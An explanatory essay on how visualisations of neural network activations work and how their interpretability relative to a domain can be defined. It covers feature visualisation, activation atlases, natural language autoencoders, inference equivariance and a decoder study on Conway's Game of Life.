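# How interpretability and features are defined for visualisations of neural network activity

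## What is a visualisation of neural activity?

A visualisation of neural activity is a display that turns the numbers inside a running artificial neural network into something a person can look at or read. Some researchers colour a text letter by letter according to how strongly one part of the network responds. Others generate pictures from noise, draw maps of a million points, or train a second network to describe the first one's numbers in English. All of these methods address the same problem. A network can sort photographs or continue a sentence very well, but its builders can learn almost nothing about how it does this from a list of its internal numbers.

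### Units, layers and hidden states

A neural network consists of many units (or neurons) that each do the same kind of small calculation. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed activation function to the total. The result is the unit's activation. For example, with inputs of 0.5 and −1, weights of 2 and 1, and a bias of 0.3, the total is 0.3. The hyperbolic tangent, a common activation function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, turns that into about 0.29.

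Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its inputs. A layer's activations, listed in order, form a vector, or a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has units. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. During training, an algorithm repeatedly measures the network's errors on a set of examples and adjusts the weights and biases slightly to reduce those errors. Nobody specifies during this process what a hidden unit should represent. In *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, Rauber, Fadel and colleagues describe a hidden layer's activations as an alternative representation of the input, learned by the network. Most visualisations try to show this representation.

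A language model is a network that predicts the next word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, ask how likely "fish" is after "Thanks for all the"; a language model answers that question for every word in its vocabulary at once. A recurrent language model takes in the text one word at a time and carries a vector, the hidden state, from each word to the next. It updates that vector by the rule

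h_t = φ(W x_t + U h_(t−1) + b)

Here t is a word's position in the text, x_t is a vector that represents that word, h_(t−1) is the hidden state from the previous word (all zeros at the start), and h_t is the new hidden state. W is the matrix of weights on the current word, U is the matrix of weights on the previous state, b is the vector of biases, and φ is the activation function, applied to each entry separately. W, U and b are the same for every word. To make its prediction, the model multiplies h_t by another matrix to get a score for each word in the vocabulary, then rescales the scores into probabilities. All the information the model retains about the text so far must be stored in h_t.

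In practice, the hidden state of this simple network mostly reflects the last few words. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The flights the airline was canceling were full", where "were" has to agree with the distant "flights" even though "airline" is nearer. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds a second vector, the memory cells, and gates. The gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at every step to control how much it erases from the memory, adds to it and passes on to the hidden state. Most large language models now use a transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the same book, call the standard architecture for building them. A transformer carries no hidden state from word to word and instead uses self-attention, which computes the activations at each position from a weighted mixture of the activations at that position and earlier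 ones.

The vector x_t is the embedding of the word at position t. The model looks it up in a table with one row of numbers for each word in its vocabulary. (Jurafsky and Martin store the words as columns, which makes no difference.) Training adjusts the table along with the other weights. A word has the same embedding wherever it occurs, so only h carries information about context. Designers often give x_t and h_t the same length, which makes them easy to confuse.

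### The display as a function

We can write a visualisation as a function v from activation vectors to displays. For a layer with d units, v takes in d numbers and returns a colour, an image, a point on a page or a sentence. If v maps two different activation vectors to the same display, a reader cannot recover the difference between them. A visualisation therefore loses the differences between vectors that it maps to the same display, and some loss is unavoidable. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah et al., 2018) describes a trade-off between preserving information and reducing it to an amount that a person can take in.

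The simplest visualisation shows only one number from the network at a time. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux kernel's source code. They picked a single memory cell and coloured each character of a passage by the cell's value at that character, from red at −1 to blue at +1. One cell started high after each line break and declined with every character until the next, so the colours make it look very much like a counter of line length. The display shows only one cell from a layer of up to 512, and the published examples are ones that happened to be legible.

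One could instead show all the units at once in a heat map, with a row for each unit and a column for each word. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) tried this in an early prototype of *LSTMVis* but abandoned it. The map became unmanageable as the number of units grew, and hue conveys quantities poorly. A heat map also puts certain units next to each other, and viewers see neighbours as related, although the order of the units plays no part in what the network computes. So a display that discards rather little information can still suggest relationships that aren't in the network. In the later version, each unit is a line running along the text. The user marks a phrase, the tool selects the units that stay above a threshold throughout it, and a search then finds other phrases with a similar pattern in a large body of text.

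### Inputs that excite a unit

Another approach is to run a large collection of inputs through the network and display the ones that activate a unit most strongly. This needs no special technique, the results are real photographs or sentences, and one can also look at inputs that activate the unit only moderately. The weakness is that things in the inputs can be correlated. If every photograph that activates a unit contains both a building and a patch of sky, one cannot tell from the photographs alone which of the two matters.

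Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, recommend building an input from scratch for this reason. The procedure reverses the roles in training, which holds the examples fixed and changes the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. Let a(x) be the unit's activation when the network receives image x. Start with an image of random noise, compute for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would raise a(x), and by how much, and take a small step accordingly:

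x ← x + η ∇a(x)

Here ∇a(x) is that list of pixel-by-pixel slopes, and η is the step size. After many repetitions, the image strongly activates the unit.

Without further constraints, this procedure produces images that are useless to look at. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) ran it on the output unit for "bell pepper" in an image classifier and got what they call a rubbish example, in which a person would not recognise a pepper. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also get fine-grained noise, and trace part of it to the way such networks downsample an image between layers. Researchers therefore restrict what the image may look like. They can penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at each step so that only patterns that withstand these changes remain, or search only among images that a second network, trained on photographs, can generate.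 Stronger restrictions make the picture look more natural, but they also make it harder to tell which parts come from the unit and which from the restriction.

A single optimised image can also mislead by showing only one side of a unit's behaviour. For one unit, the procedure produced eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimised several images that had to differ from one another, some had no eyes and showed mostly fur. They needed both these images and the photographs that activated the unit to infer that it responded to fur-like textures. The photographs included a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of a dog's coat.

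Such an image depicts a unit, not a particular activation vector, much as an entry in a map's key explains a symbol. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues run a photograph through the network, pair each unit's activation with the image for that unit, and sort the pairs by activation strength. A photograph of a labrador then produces a row of icons resembling floppy ears, snouts and fur.

### Maps of many vectors

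All of the displays so far deal with one unit or one input at a time. A projection plots many activation vectors, one for each input, as dots on a page, so that vectors close together in the original space tend to appear close together. The most popular methods, t-SNE and UMAP, preserve neighbourhoods much better than long distances. They also arrange all the dots jointly, so each dot's position depends on the others in the sample.

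Rauber and colleagues projected the last hidden layer of a handwritten-digit recognition network for 2,000 test images, and coloured each image's dot by its digit. After training, the ten digits formed clearly separate islands. The researchers also projected the layer before training, when its weights were random. They measured separation by the percentage of each dot's six nearest neighbours that showed the same digit. This averaged 83.78 per cent for the untrained network and 89.12 per cent for the raw pixels, compared with about 10 per cent for dots scattered at random. Training made the separation much clearer, but a good part of the structure was already in the images, which a projection of the trained network alone cannot show.

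Dots can also show that the network represents two inputs similarly, but not in what respect. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) addresses this with the activation atlas, which combines a projection with optimised images. The team ran a million photographs through an image classifier called InceptionV1 and kept the activation vector for one randomly chosen patch of each. They projected the million vectors onto a plane, laid a grid over it, averaged the vectors within each cell, and optimised an image to match each average. The result looks like a map, with animal heads in one corner, lettering in another, and sand that gradually changes into beach and then open water.

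The map has several limits, most of which the team lists. It covers only the kinds of activation that occur in the sample. Averaging can hide variation within a cell, and a different grid or projection method can give a different map. A smooth path across the page, such as from one piece of fruit to many, may not be smooth in the original space. The largest limit is probably that units can be active together in a vast number of combinations, and a flat map of typical cases gives little idea of which others are possible.

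### Decoders

A decoder is an additional program, usually a trained one, that converts an activation vector into an object such as a position on a game board or a sentence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a natural language autoencoder, which produces sentences. One copy of a language model receives an activation vector in place of a word embedding and writes a short description. A second copy receives only the description and outputs a vector. Training rewards the pair for bringing that vector close to the original. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that the descriptions are tested through reconstruction because nobody knows what a given activation encodes, so they can't be marked right or wrong directly. The reconstructed vectors account for 60 to 80 per cent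 of the variation among the originals.

A related tool, the activation oracle, takes a question along with the activations and returns an answer. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, name hallucination and vagueness as the main problems with existing oracles. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), the answer is also plain text with no indication of how certain it is, so weak and strong signals in the activations can produce the same sentence. Verbal labels also lose detail. For example, InceptionV1 contains several units that respond to floppy ears, and they appear to differ in the droopiness, length and surroundings of the ears. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues point out that a verbal label hides these differences.

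### Readable, faithful, useful

People praise visualisations for being readable, faithful and useful, often all at once, but it is better to treat these qualities separately. A visualisation is readable if a person can draw conclusions from it, which depends on the vocabulary they already know, such as that of chess or English grammar. It is faithful if it correctly shows what the network represents or uses, and useful if it helps someone do something.

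The rubbish image for "bell pepper" is faithful in the narrow sense that the unit responds to it, but no one can read it. The sentences a natural language autoencoder produces are readable but can be false. Given a text about a royal dynasty, for example, the decoder may write that the text names a particular king when it does not. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training could not be expected to prevent this, because the second copy only needs enough information to pick out the right vector, and a false description can supply that as well as a true one. The argument seems right about the reconstruction score, but it does not establish how often the descriptions are true, which has to be checked by other means.

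A visualisation of neural activity can be useful even if some of its details are false. When an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the sentences decoded from its activity repeatedly included the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to check the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with untranslated replies. The faulty data could be inspected directly, without trusting the decoded sentences.

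A display can also serve one purpose and fail at another. Carter and colleagues guessed from an atlas that the classifier was using the same detector for the stitching on a baseball and the teeth and gums of a shark. They pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the classifier's answer changed to "great white shark". Ten such patches, each tried on 1,000 images, changed the answer to the intended one about 40% of the time. But they consider atlases inadequate for researchers who want to improve a model, because comparing the atlases of two slightly different networks reveals hardly anything.

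## What does it mean for a visualisation to be interpretable relative to a domain?

How readable a visualisation is depends on the vocabulary a person already has, so a definition of interpretability has to account for the reader. Existing definitions differ mainly in how much they specify about that reader.

A common starting point is the definition of interpretability by Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*: "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". They acknowledge that nobody has a formal definition of an explanation, and their wording doesn't specify which human. They give the example of a clinician who already thinks of autism and ADHD as developmental diseases and can take them in as a group. They call such groupings cognitive chunks, and expect the right kind and number of chunks to vary with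 the reader's expertise. The time available also varies, since someone deciding at a patient's bedside has to understand an explanation quickly, while a scientist may have days.

The word "understandable" is also too weak for a useful definition. Anyone can understand the sentence "unit 212 has an activation of 0.9", but hardly anyone can conclude anything from it.

### Terms from a domain

*A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) keeps the formula but defines "explanations" and "understandable terms" more narrowly. Explanations should ideally be if-then rules, or at least supply the key elements for constructing them. Understandable terms should come from domain knowledge related to the network's task. In computer vision, for example, the raw input is pixels, and the understandable terms are image patches or visual concepts such as colours, materials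 and objects. In bioinformatics, the raw input is a sequence, and the terms are motifs, which are short recurring patterns. For language, the survey lists word embeddings as the raw input and words as the understandable terms, so it treats embeddings as data that must be translated into words to be understood.

This definition allows an interpretable system to be very large. Zhang and colleagues count the source code of the Linux operating system as interpretable because its terms are familiar and its rules explicit, even though it might overwhelm a developer. Others require that a person can simulate the system in their head in a short time, which is impossible for Linux. They disagree because familiar terms and a manageable amount of them are separate requirements, and a display can meet either one without the other.

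Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, concludes that interpretability can't have an all-purpose definition because it is specific to a domain. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, state as a principle that an interpretable model obeys constraints that make it easier for people to understand, and that the right constraints can differ dramatically between domains. For example, a model that works from a table of patients' ages and past strokes is usually easier to understand if it uses only a few of the columns, but a photograph classifier that used only a few pixels would be no easier to understand. Both works are about models built to be interpretable from the start, not displays of existing networks, but a display that suits one domain may likewise be useless in another.

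A domain's vocabulary also limits which conclusions a reader can draw. Rudin discusses saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a classifier's answer. In one example, the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Such maps describe the network's behaviour only in terms of places in the image, so a reader can work out which parts the network relies on but not how it uses them.

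### Interpretation as a map between two spaces

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, put the problem mathematically. The state of a model is a point in a vector space E_m, whose axes correspond to quantities such as pixel values and activations. People think in a different space, E_h, whose axes correspond to human concepts. An interpretation is a function from the first space to the second:

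g : E_m → E_h

The function need not be perfect. It may fail to explain parts of E_m, and it will never cover every concept that people have.

Kim and colleagues build such functions from examples. To define "striped", an analyst collects a few dozen pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and runs both sets through the network. A simple classifier then learns a flat boundary between the two groups of activation vectors in one layer. The direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the striped side, represents the concept. For each picture of a zebra, the analyst can then calculate whether moving the layer's activations slightly in that direction would raise the network's score for "zebra". The concept's score for that class is the share of zebra pictures for which it would.

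This procedure always produces a direction, even if the "concept" is a random set of pictures. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat it, typically 500 times, with different random pictures for comparison, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5 across the repetitions. So being able to translate activations into a concept is not, on its own, evidence that the concept matters to the network.

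The map g also doesn't specify what a person should be able to work out from the concepts it assigns to activations.

### Inference equivariance

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, add the reader as a second function. Let m be the function that someone wants to understand, such as a trained network. Let h be that person's own way of reasoning from inputs to outputs, and let τ be a translation from the model's variables into the person's. Then m is interpretable to h through τ if

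τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x.

The left side computes the model's answer and then translates it. The right side translates the input, and the person reasons from that translation. If the two results always match, the function is interpretable to that person. Barbiero and colleagues call this property inference equivariance.

The running example uses images of coloured digits, simplified here so that every digit is a zero or a one. The model receives two numbers, X₁ and X₂, and returns Y. In the translation, X₁ = 1 means "it is a one", X₂ = 1 means "it is red" and Y = 1 means "it is even". For a zero that isn't red, the model receives (0, 0) and returns 1, which translates to "even". A person who is told "not a one, not red" also concludes that the digit is even. For this image, running the model and translating its output gives the same answer as translating the input and letting a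 person reason from it. The other images would need the same check.

The equation formalises the older idea that a method is interpretable if a user can correctly predict its results. Barbiero and colleagues infer from it that any function is interpretable in principle, because some translation and some way of reasoning will satisfy the equation. Calling a network interpretable without naming a user is therefore incomplete. They also infer that interpretability comes in degrees, since the two routes may agree for some inputs and not for others.

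There are usually too many possible inputs to check the equation exhaustively. A black-and-white image of only 10 by 10 pixels has 2^100 possible versions, or about 1.3 × 10^30. (This is far fewer than the number of atoms in the observable universe, although Barbiero and colleagues say it is more.) Their remedy is to describe each input by a small number K of concepts and check combinations of concepts instead. Ten yes-or-no concepts have only 1,024 combinations, and one check covers every image with the same description. This works only if the concepts contain everything about the input that affects the output, which is a substantial claim about a trained network and needs its own evidence.

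Some translations cannot work. If τ translated both X₁ = 0 and X₁ = 1 as "it is a one", the person would have to give the same answer for a zero and a one, while the model gives different answers. If people study a second model that imitates the first, the translation from the original to the imitation and the translation from the imitation to the person must both hold. Displays that a trained decoder produces also require two translations to hold.

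### From models to displays

Barbiero and colleagues define interpretability for models and do not discuss visualisations, so applying their definition to displays requires an adaptation. The display v takes the place of the translation τ. For a recurrent network, m is a single update, which takes the current state s and the next symbol x and produces a new state. The reader h sees the current display and the next symbol, and predicts the next display. The condition becomes

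v(m(s, x)) = h(v(s), x).

A display is interpretable relative to a domain to the extent that this equation holds for a reader who uses only that domain's vocabulary and rules. The domain could be English grammar, bracket depth or a game. For example, *Visualizing Neural Network Imagination* (Wichers, Tao et al., 2024) decodes hidden states as boards of Conway's Game of Life. Predicting the next display is only one kind of conclusion a reader might draw, but it is easy to check.

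The adaptation is stricter than the original in one respect, because the domain fixes the reader's rules before anyone looks at the network, whereas Barbiero and colleagues allow any h.

The equation also shows when a display can lose information harmlessly. Suppose that v shows two states s and s′ identically. Whatever rules the reader uses, they must then make the same prediction for both states when given the same next symbol. The equation can therefore hold for both only if, for every possible next symbol, the network's two next states also look identical.

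### A unit that counts brackets

A hypothetical recurrent network reads text one character at a time, and one of its units counts how many brackets are open, up to a maximum of 3. The unit's activation is 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and the display multiplies this by four to show a whole number. The domain is bracket depth, which has two rules: an opening bracket raises the depth by one, and a closing bracket lowers it by one. A closing bracket is not allowed at depth 0, because there is nothing to close. This leaves 7 valid pairs of displayed state and next symbol.

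| Display now | Next symbol | Display afterwards | Prediction from bracket depth | Prediction from position in the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ( | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | ( | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | ( | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | ( | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | ) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | ) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | ) | 2 | 2 | 4 |

A reader who knows about bracket depth predicts 6 of the 7 correctly. The exception is an opening bracket at depth 3, where the reader expects 4 but the unit stays at 3. The display is therefore mostly interpretable relative to bracket depth.

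The fraction 6/7 gives each pair equal weight, but the pairs are not equally common in real texts. If a text never nests brackets more than three deep, the reader is right at every step. In the text "(((())))", the fourth bracket takes the true depth to 4 while the display stays at 3, and from then on the display is one too low. The reader still predicts the next three displays correctly. These predictions count even though the display no longer matches the text, because the definition concerns conclusions about the network, not its input. At the last bracket the reader sees a depth of 0 followed by a closing bracket, which the rules do not allow, and so can tell that something went wrong earlier.

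Adding a rule that an opening bracket at 3 changes nothing would make the reader right about all 7 pairs. But that rule is a fact about this network, not about brackets, so the domain has changed to something like "bracket depth up to 3". This seems reasonable for a single exception, though with hundreds of them the reader would in effect be memorising the network.

Changing the reader's rules can't fix every failure. Suppose the display showed only "outside" for state 0 and "inside" for states 1, 2 and 3. After a closing bracket, state 1 leads to "outside", while states 2 and 3 lead to "inside". A reader who sees "inside" can't tell which of the three states the unit is in, so the best guess is that the display will still show "inside". This again gives 6 correct predictions out of 7, but here the error comes from the display rather than the reader's rules.

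The last column of the table shows the same unit read in an unsuitable domain. This reader has seen the memory cell that Karpathy and colleagues found, which tracked position in a line, and assumes this unit does the same. The reader therefore expects every character, whether it opens or closes a bracket, to raise the number by one, and gets only 3 of the 7 right. The same display is just as legible, but it is much less interpretable relative to line position than to bracket depth.

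### Three premises about the reader

Failures like these have different causes, which a later theory helps to separate. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) begins with a reader it calls a bounded formal user. This reader has a fixed vocabulary, a way of giving each term a value, and limited time or computing power. For example, the reader might judge an object round to degree 0.9 and small to degree 0.3, and therefore "small and round" to degree 0.27. The theory has three premises about what makes a model interpretable to such a reader, each expressed in terms of changes that should or shouldn't make a difference.

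The first premise is concept alignment, where each term means the same thing in the model as it does to the reader. A score of 1.3 for "size" is meaningless by itself, so we test alignment by comparing how scores change. If someone enlarges the apple in a picture, the reader's score for size goes up, and the model's should too.

The second premise, concept-prediction dependency, requires that the shared concepts determine the model's output. If the model and the reader share only the concepts of roundness and size, turning an apple upside down should not change the output, because it changes neither property.

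The third is hypothesis space alignment: the model should combine concepts only in ways that the reader can follow. A rule with a thousand conditions may be perfectly well formed and still be no use to anyone. Barbiero and colleagues describe the permitted combinations by the changes that leave them as they are. Suppose that a reader can handle only straight-line relationships. These are the (continuous) functions that equal the average of their values at equal distances on either side:

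f(c) = ½ [f(c + δ) + f(c − δ)] for every δ.

The function f(c) = c passes this test. For f(c) = c², the right side comes to c² + δ², so it fails.

The bracket display meets the second premise because the next display depends only on the current one and the next symbol. It meets the third because adding or subtracting one is easy. It fails the first only at depth 3, where another opening bracket increases the text's depth but leaves the display unchanged. The "inside" and "outside" display fails the second premise because the same display and symbol can lead to different next displays.

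The third premise matters more than this small example suggests. Given a raw list of all the activations in a hidden state, a reader who has the network's weights and knows arithmetic could in principle calculate the next list exactly. By the equation alone, the list would therefore be completely interpretable relative to arithmetic, and every network would be interpretable without any visualisation. The list fails the third premise because no person could do the calculation in a reasonable time.

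Barbiero and colleagues point out that the premises are a choice. Different premises give a different theory of interpretability, much as different postulates give a different geometry. For instance, a computer program that reads displays might need the first two premises but only a much weaker version of the third.

### Can a free choice of translation make anything interpretable?

If any function is interpretable under some translation, the word "interpretable" seems to become meaningless. For example, suppose a reader treats the bracket unit as a volume control with four settings, where an opening bracket means pressing "up" and a closing bracket means pressing "down". Pressing "up" at the top setting changes nothing. This reader therefore predicts all 7 transitions correctly and does better than the reader who knows about brackets, but nobody would conclude that the network represents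 loudness.

Barbiero and colleagues describe a similar case with Latin labels, where a translation can swap the words for "zero" and "one" and still get the right answer about whether a digit is even. They call this a reasoning shortcut and conclude that choosing the intended translation takes additional information. For the bracket unit, that information is easy to find because the input symbols are brackets. A translation should leave them as brackets, which rules out the volume control. Concepts inside a network have no such obvious reference, so researchers have to compare the display with examples that people have labelled.

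The problem is worse when the translation is a powerful program. This can happen in causal abstraction, a framework that Barbiero and colleagues drew on for their definition. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) treat an algorithm as a correct description of a network if the two respond alike to interventions. To test this, researchers replace an intermediate value in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check that the outputs still match. A translation determines which change in the network corresponds to the change in the algorithm, and researchers can train a program to find that translation. This can reveal an algorithm that is not apparent from the weights.

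Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can pass this test for any algorithm if there are no limits on the translation. The most important assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. A powerful enough translation can then work out the input from the activations and do the rest of the computation itself. In the same way, a decoder could display the correct bracket depth for a network that doesn't count brackets, by counting them itself.

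Sutter and colleagues also found such translations in practice. One task was indirect object identification, in which a language model has to choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence. They trained flexible translations to match untrained language models, with random weights, to an algorithm for the task. The models' outputs agreed with the algorithm's in 100% of the interventions. The researchers also matched the algorithm to the smallest trained models in the Pythia family, which cannot do the task.

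An obvious reply is to restrict the translation, for instance to linear functions, which can only add up weighted activations. The proof does not apply to these. The display of the bracket unit is linear, since it only multiplies by four. But there is good evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, which a linear display would miss. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a translation may be, which is the dilemma their title refers to.

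This changes what a claim about interpretability has to include, but given the evidence below, I think the notion is still useful.

We learn little from a claim that a display is interpretable relative to a domain unless we also know how complex the display was allowed to be and how well equally complex displays do on an untrained network. The same experiments suggest that this comparison is informative, because simpler translations were enough for a perfect match as training progressed. Displaying less of the network also makes such a claim more informative. For example, the bracket unit takes only four values, so texts of depth 3 and depth 4 can leave it in the same state, and no translation of that unit alone can then distinguish them.

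### Different readers and missing words

Zhong (2026) observes in *GFGE* that two people may take different meanings from the same display. Interpretability is still not just a matter of opinion, because once we specify the readers, we can compare their predictions with what the network does. The two readers in the table disagree about what the number means, and one is right 6 times and the other 3 times. A better key is enough to resolve some disagreements. Karpathy and colleagues coloured low values red and high values blue, and someone used to weather maps could easily assume the opposite, so the key should count as part of the display.

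Readers also differ in what they want to know. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes explainability, which is explanation for ordinary people, from interpretability in a narrower sense, which is explanation for theorists. For example, telling a patient why a system diagnosed a disease usually requires avoiding technical terms, while explaining to theorists how a language model encodes a model of the world can be quite technical. A display may be interpretable relative to the theorist's domain but not the patient's, so showing that theorists can interpret it is not evidence that patients can, or vice versa.

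A harder problem is that a domain may have no words for what the network represents. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that networks often rely on concepts that are not obvious to humans. The second premise of the Standard Interpretable Model offers a way to notice when a word is missing. Suppose a network reads both round and square brackets and predicts which kind will close next. Two texts can have the same nesting depth but lead to different predictions, because the bracket to be closed is round in one and square in the other. Depth alone can't explain the difference, so the vocabulary must be missing something, here the type of bracket.

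Adding words to a domain may not be enough, because the domain also needs ways to combine them. Chalmers describes a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active. It could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and a display that only lists active concepts would look the same in both cases. Even a display of the whole sentence would not show whether the system treats it as a goal or as a description of the world.

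People can extend a domain when they find such gaps. Kim and colleagues' method requires only a set of examples of a concept, not an existing word for it. "Bracket depth up to 3" is a new term, but it takes only a moment to learn. It is uncertain whether this will always work. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's name for the hope that it will is the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise. They argue that if the conjecture is false, explaining networks through their internal mechanisms is intractable. Even if it is true, people have to learn each new term, and a theorist who studies networks has time to learn many more of them than a patient who wants to understand a diagnosis.

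## Can hidden activity be decoded into pictures or words from a chosen domain?

A decoder is easiest to check when researchers already know what it should display. Wichers and colleagues chose Conway's Game of Life because a few lines of code produce the correct board at every step. Nobody has a list of correct answers for a language model's activations, so people who decode those into words have had to check their results indirectly.

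### Boards from the Game of Life

The Game of Life has no players and runs on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. Each cell has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones, and all cells update at once. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, and any other live cell dies. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive. Three live cells in a horizontal row form a pattern called a blinker. The middle cell has two live neighbours and survives. The end cells have one each and die, while the dead cells directly above and below the middle have three each and come alive. The row becomes a column, and one step later it is a row again.

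Wichers and colleagues trained networks to take in one board and output the board a few steps later. An encoder turns the first board into a hidden state, a recurrent layer updates that state several times with the same weights, and a decoder turns the last state into a board. In the version with three steps, training compares the output with only the fourth board, not the second or third.

After training, the researchers also ran the decoder on the intermediate hidden states. They expected the network to work out the fourth board one step at a time, in which case the decoder might display the second and third boards. The decoder can fail to display those boards even if the network computes them, because the network may store them in a format that the decoder never learned.

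The autoencoder loss makes a common format more likely. It connects the encoder E directly to the decoder D and penalises any difference between the first board s₁ and its reconstruction:

‖D(E(s₁)) − s₁‖²

Training averages this loss with the ordinary loss on the final board, so the same decoder has to work both before the first update and after the last. The decoder can't advance every board by one step on its own, because it would then get the first board wrong.

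The team also tried an adversarial loss. Another network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish real Life boards from decoded ones, while the decoder learns to produce boards that the discriminator classifies as real. The team added this loss after training the rest of the network and let it change only the decoder's weights, so the hidden states stayed the same. The loss rewards boards that look like real Life boards, even if they are not the correct ones.

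### How the score works

Let s₁ to s_m be the true boards, and h₁ to h_n the boards decoded from the n intermediate hidden states, with every cell rounded to 0 or 1. The score is

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ f(hᵢ, sⱼ) / min(n, m − 2)

where i runs from 1 to n, and j from 2 to m − 1. The sum leaves out the first and last true boards because the network trained on them. If fewer than 95% of the cells agree, f is 0. Otherwise f is 1, or 0.5 if another decoded board has already matched the same true board.

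Three steps of Life give four true boards, two of them intermediate, and the network has two intermediate hidden states, so the denominator is min(2, 2) = 2. If both decoded boards match s₂ and neither matches s₃, the first match earns 1 and the repeat earns 0.5, so the score is 1.5/2 = 0.75. The score can exceed 1. A network that makes three updates for two steps of Life has two intermediate states but only one intermediate board, so if both states decode to that board, the score is 1.5/1 = 1.5.

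Wichers and colleagues averaged each run's score over 10,000 sequences and kept only networks that predicted the final board with 99% accuracy in training.

| Steps | Autoencoder loss | Weights shared between updates | Runs | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes | yes | 6 | 1.00 |
| 3 | yes | yes | 42 | 0.99 |
| 4 | yes | yes | 33 | 0.93 |
| 3 | no | yes | 22 | 0.56 |
| 3 | yes | no | 20 | 0.40 |

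The top rows are about as good as a decoding result can get. The networks in the bottom two rows predicted the final board just as well, so their low scores aren't evidence that they skipped the intermediate boards. They may have stored those boards in a form the decoder couldn't use. Much of the readability therefore comes from building and training the network with the decoder in mind, and most networks that people want to understand weren't made that way.

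The scores are also somewhat inflated because, for each run, the team trained one decoder with the adversarial loss and one without, and reported whichever scored higher. Among the 16 networks that made three updates for two steps of Life, the mean score was 0.58 without the adversarial loss and 0.65 with it, but 0.73 when the team took the better decoder each time. Choosing the better decoder requires the true boards, so this can't be done in a domain where they are unknown.

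The order in which the networks learned is stronger evidence. In 15 networks with three steps, the decoded second board reached 98% accuracy an average of 5,533 training steps before the fourth board did, and the decoded third board 2,773 training steps before. This is what one would expect if the networks, which were trained only on the fourth board, needed the earlier boards to compute it.

Inference equivariance means that a reader who knows the rules can predict the next display from the current one. A perfect score doesn't guarantee this, because the score doesn't depend on the order of the displays. For example, the network would score 1 if its first hidden state decoded to the third board and its second hidden state to the second board. But a reader who applied the rules of Life to the first display would predict the fourth board, when the next display actually shows the second.

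### When is a 95% match a match?

The threshold's strictness depends on the size of the board, which Wichers and colleagues do not give. A blinker changes four cells at each step. A decoder that shows the blinker at the wrong step on an otherwise empty 5 by 5 board gets 21 of 25 cells right, or 84%, and fails. The same error passes on a 9 by 9 board, and on a 32 by 32 board it leaves 1,020 of 1,024 cells right, or 99.6%. A decoder that showed no live cells at all would do slightly better, with only three cells wrong.

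The threshold is much more reliable for crowded boards. If half the cells are alive at random, about 45% of all cells change in the first step, so a board from the wrong step would fail the threshold at any reasonable board size. The team started from random boards, though it sometimes ran the rules on them first to get more interesting patterns, so the threshold was probably adequate for most of its sequences. For sparse boards, it would help to compare each decoded board with the steps before and after the right one.

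### Realistic boards and correct boards

Both positions of a blinker are realistic, so a discriminator trained on thousands of Life boards has no basis for scoring one higher than the other. A larger board or a stricter threshold would not solve this problem with the adversarial loss.

Training for realism often brought the decoded boards closer to the true ones. It raised the mean score from 0.15 to 0.71 for networks that had to compute three steps of Life in two updates, and from 0.11 to 0.40 for networks with separate weights for each update. Without the autoencoder loss, the score did not improve (0.44 before and 0.43 after). A plausible explanation is that the hidden states often held the right board in a slightly unfamiliar format, and that the decoder learned to handle the difference when trained to produce crisp boards. Where the format is too different, or the hidden state holds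 no board, the same training can make the decoder produce a convincing but false board. The researchers could tell these cases apart only because they had the true boards.

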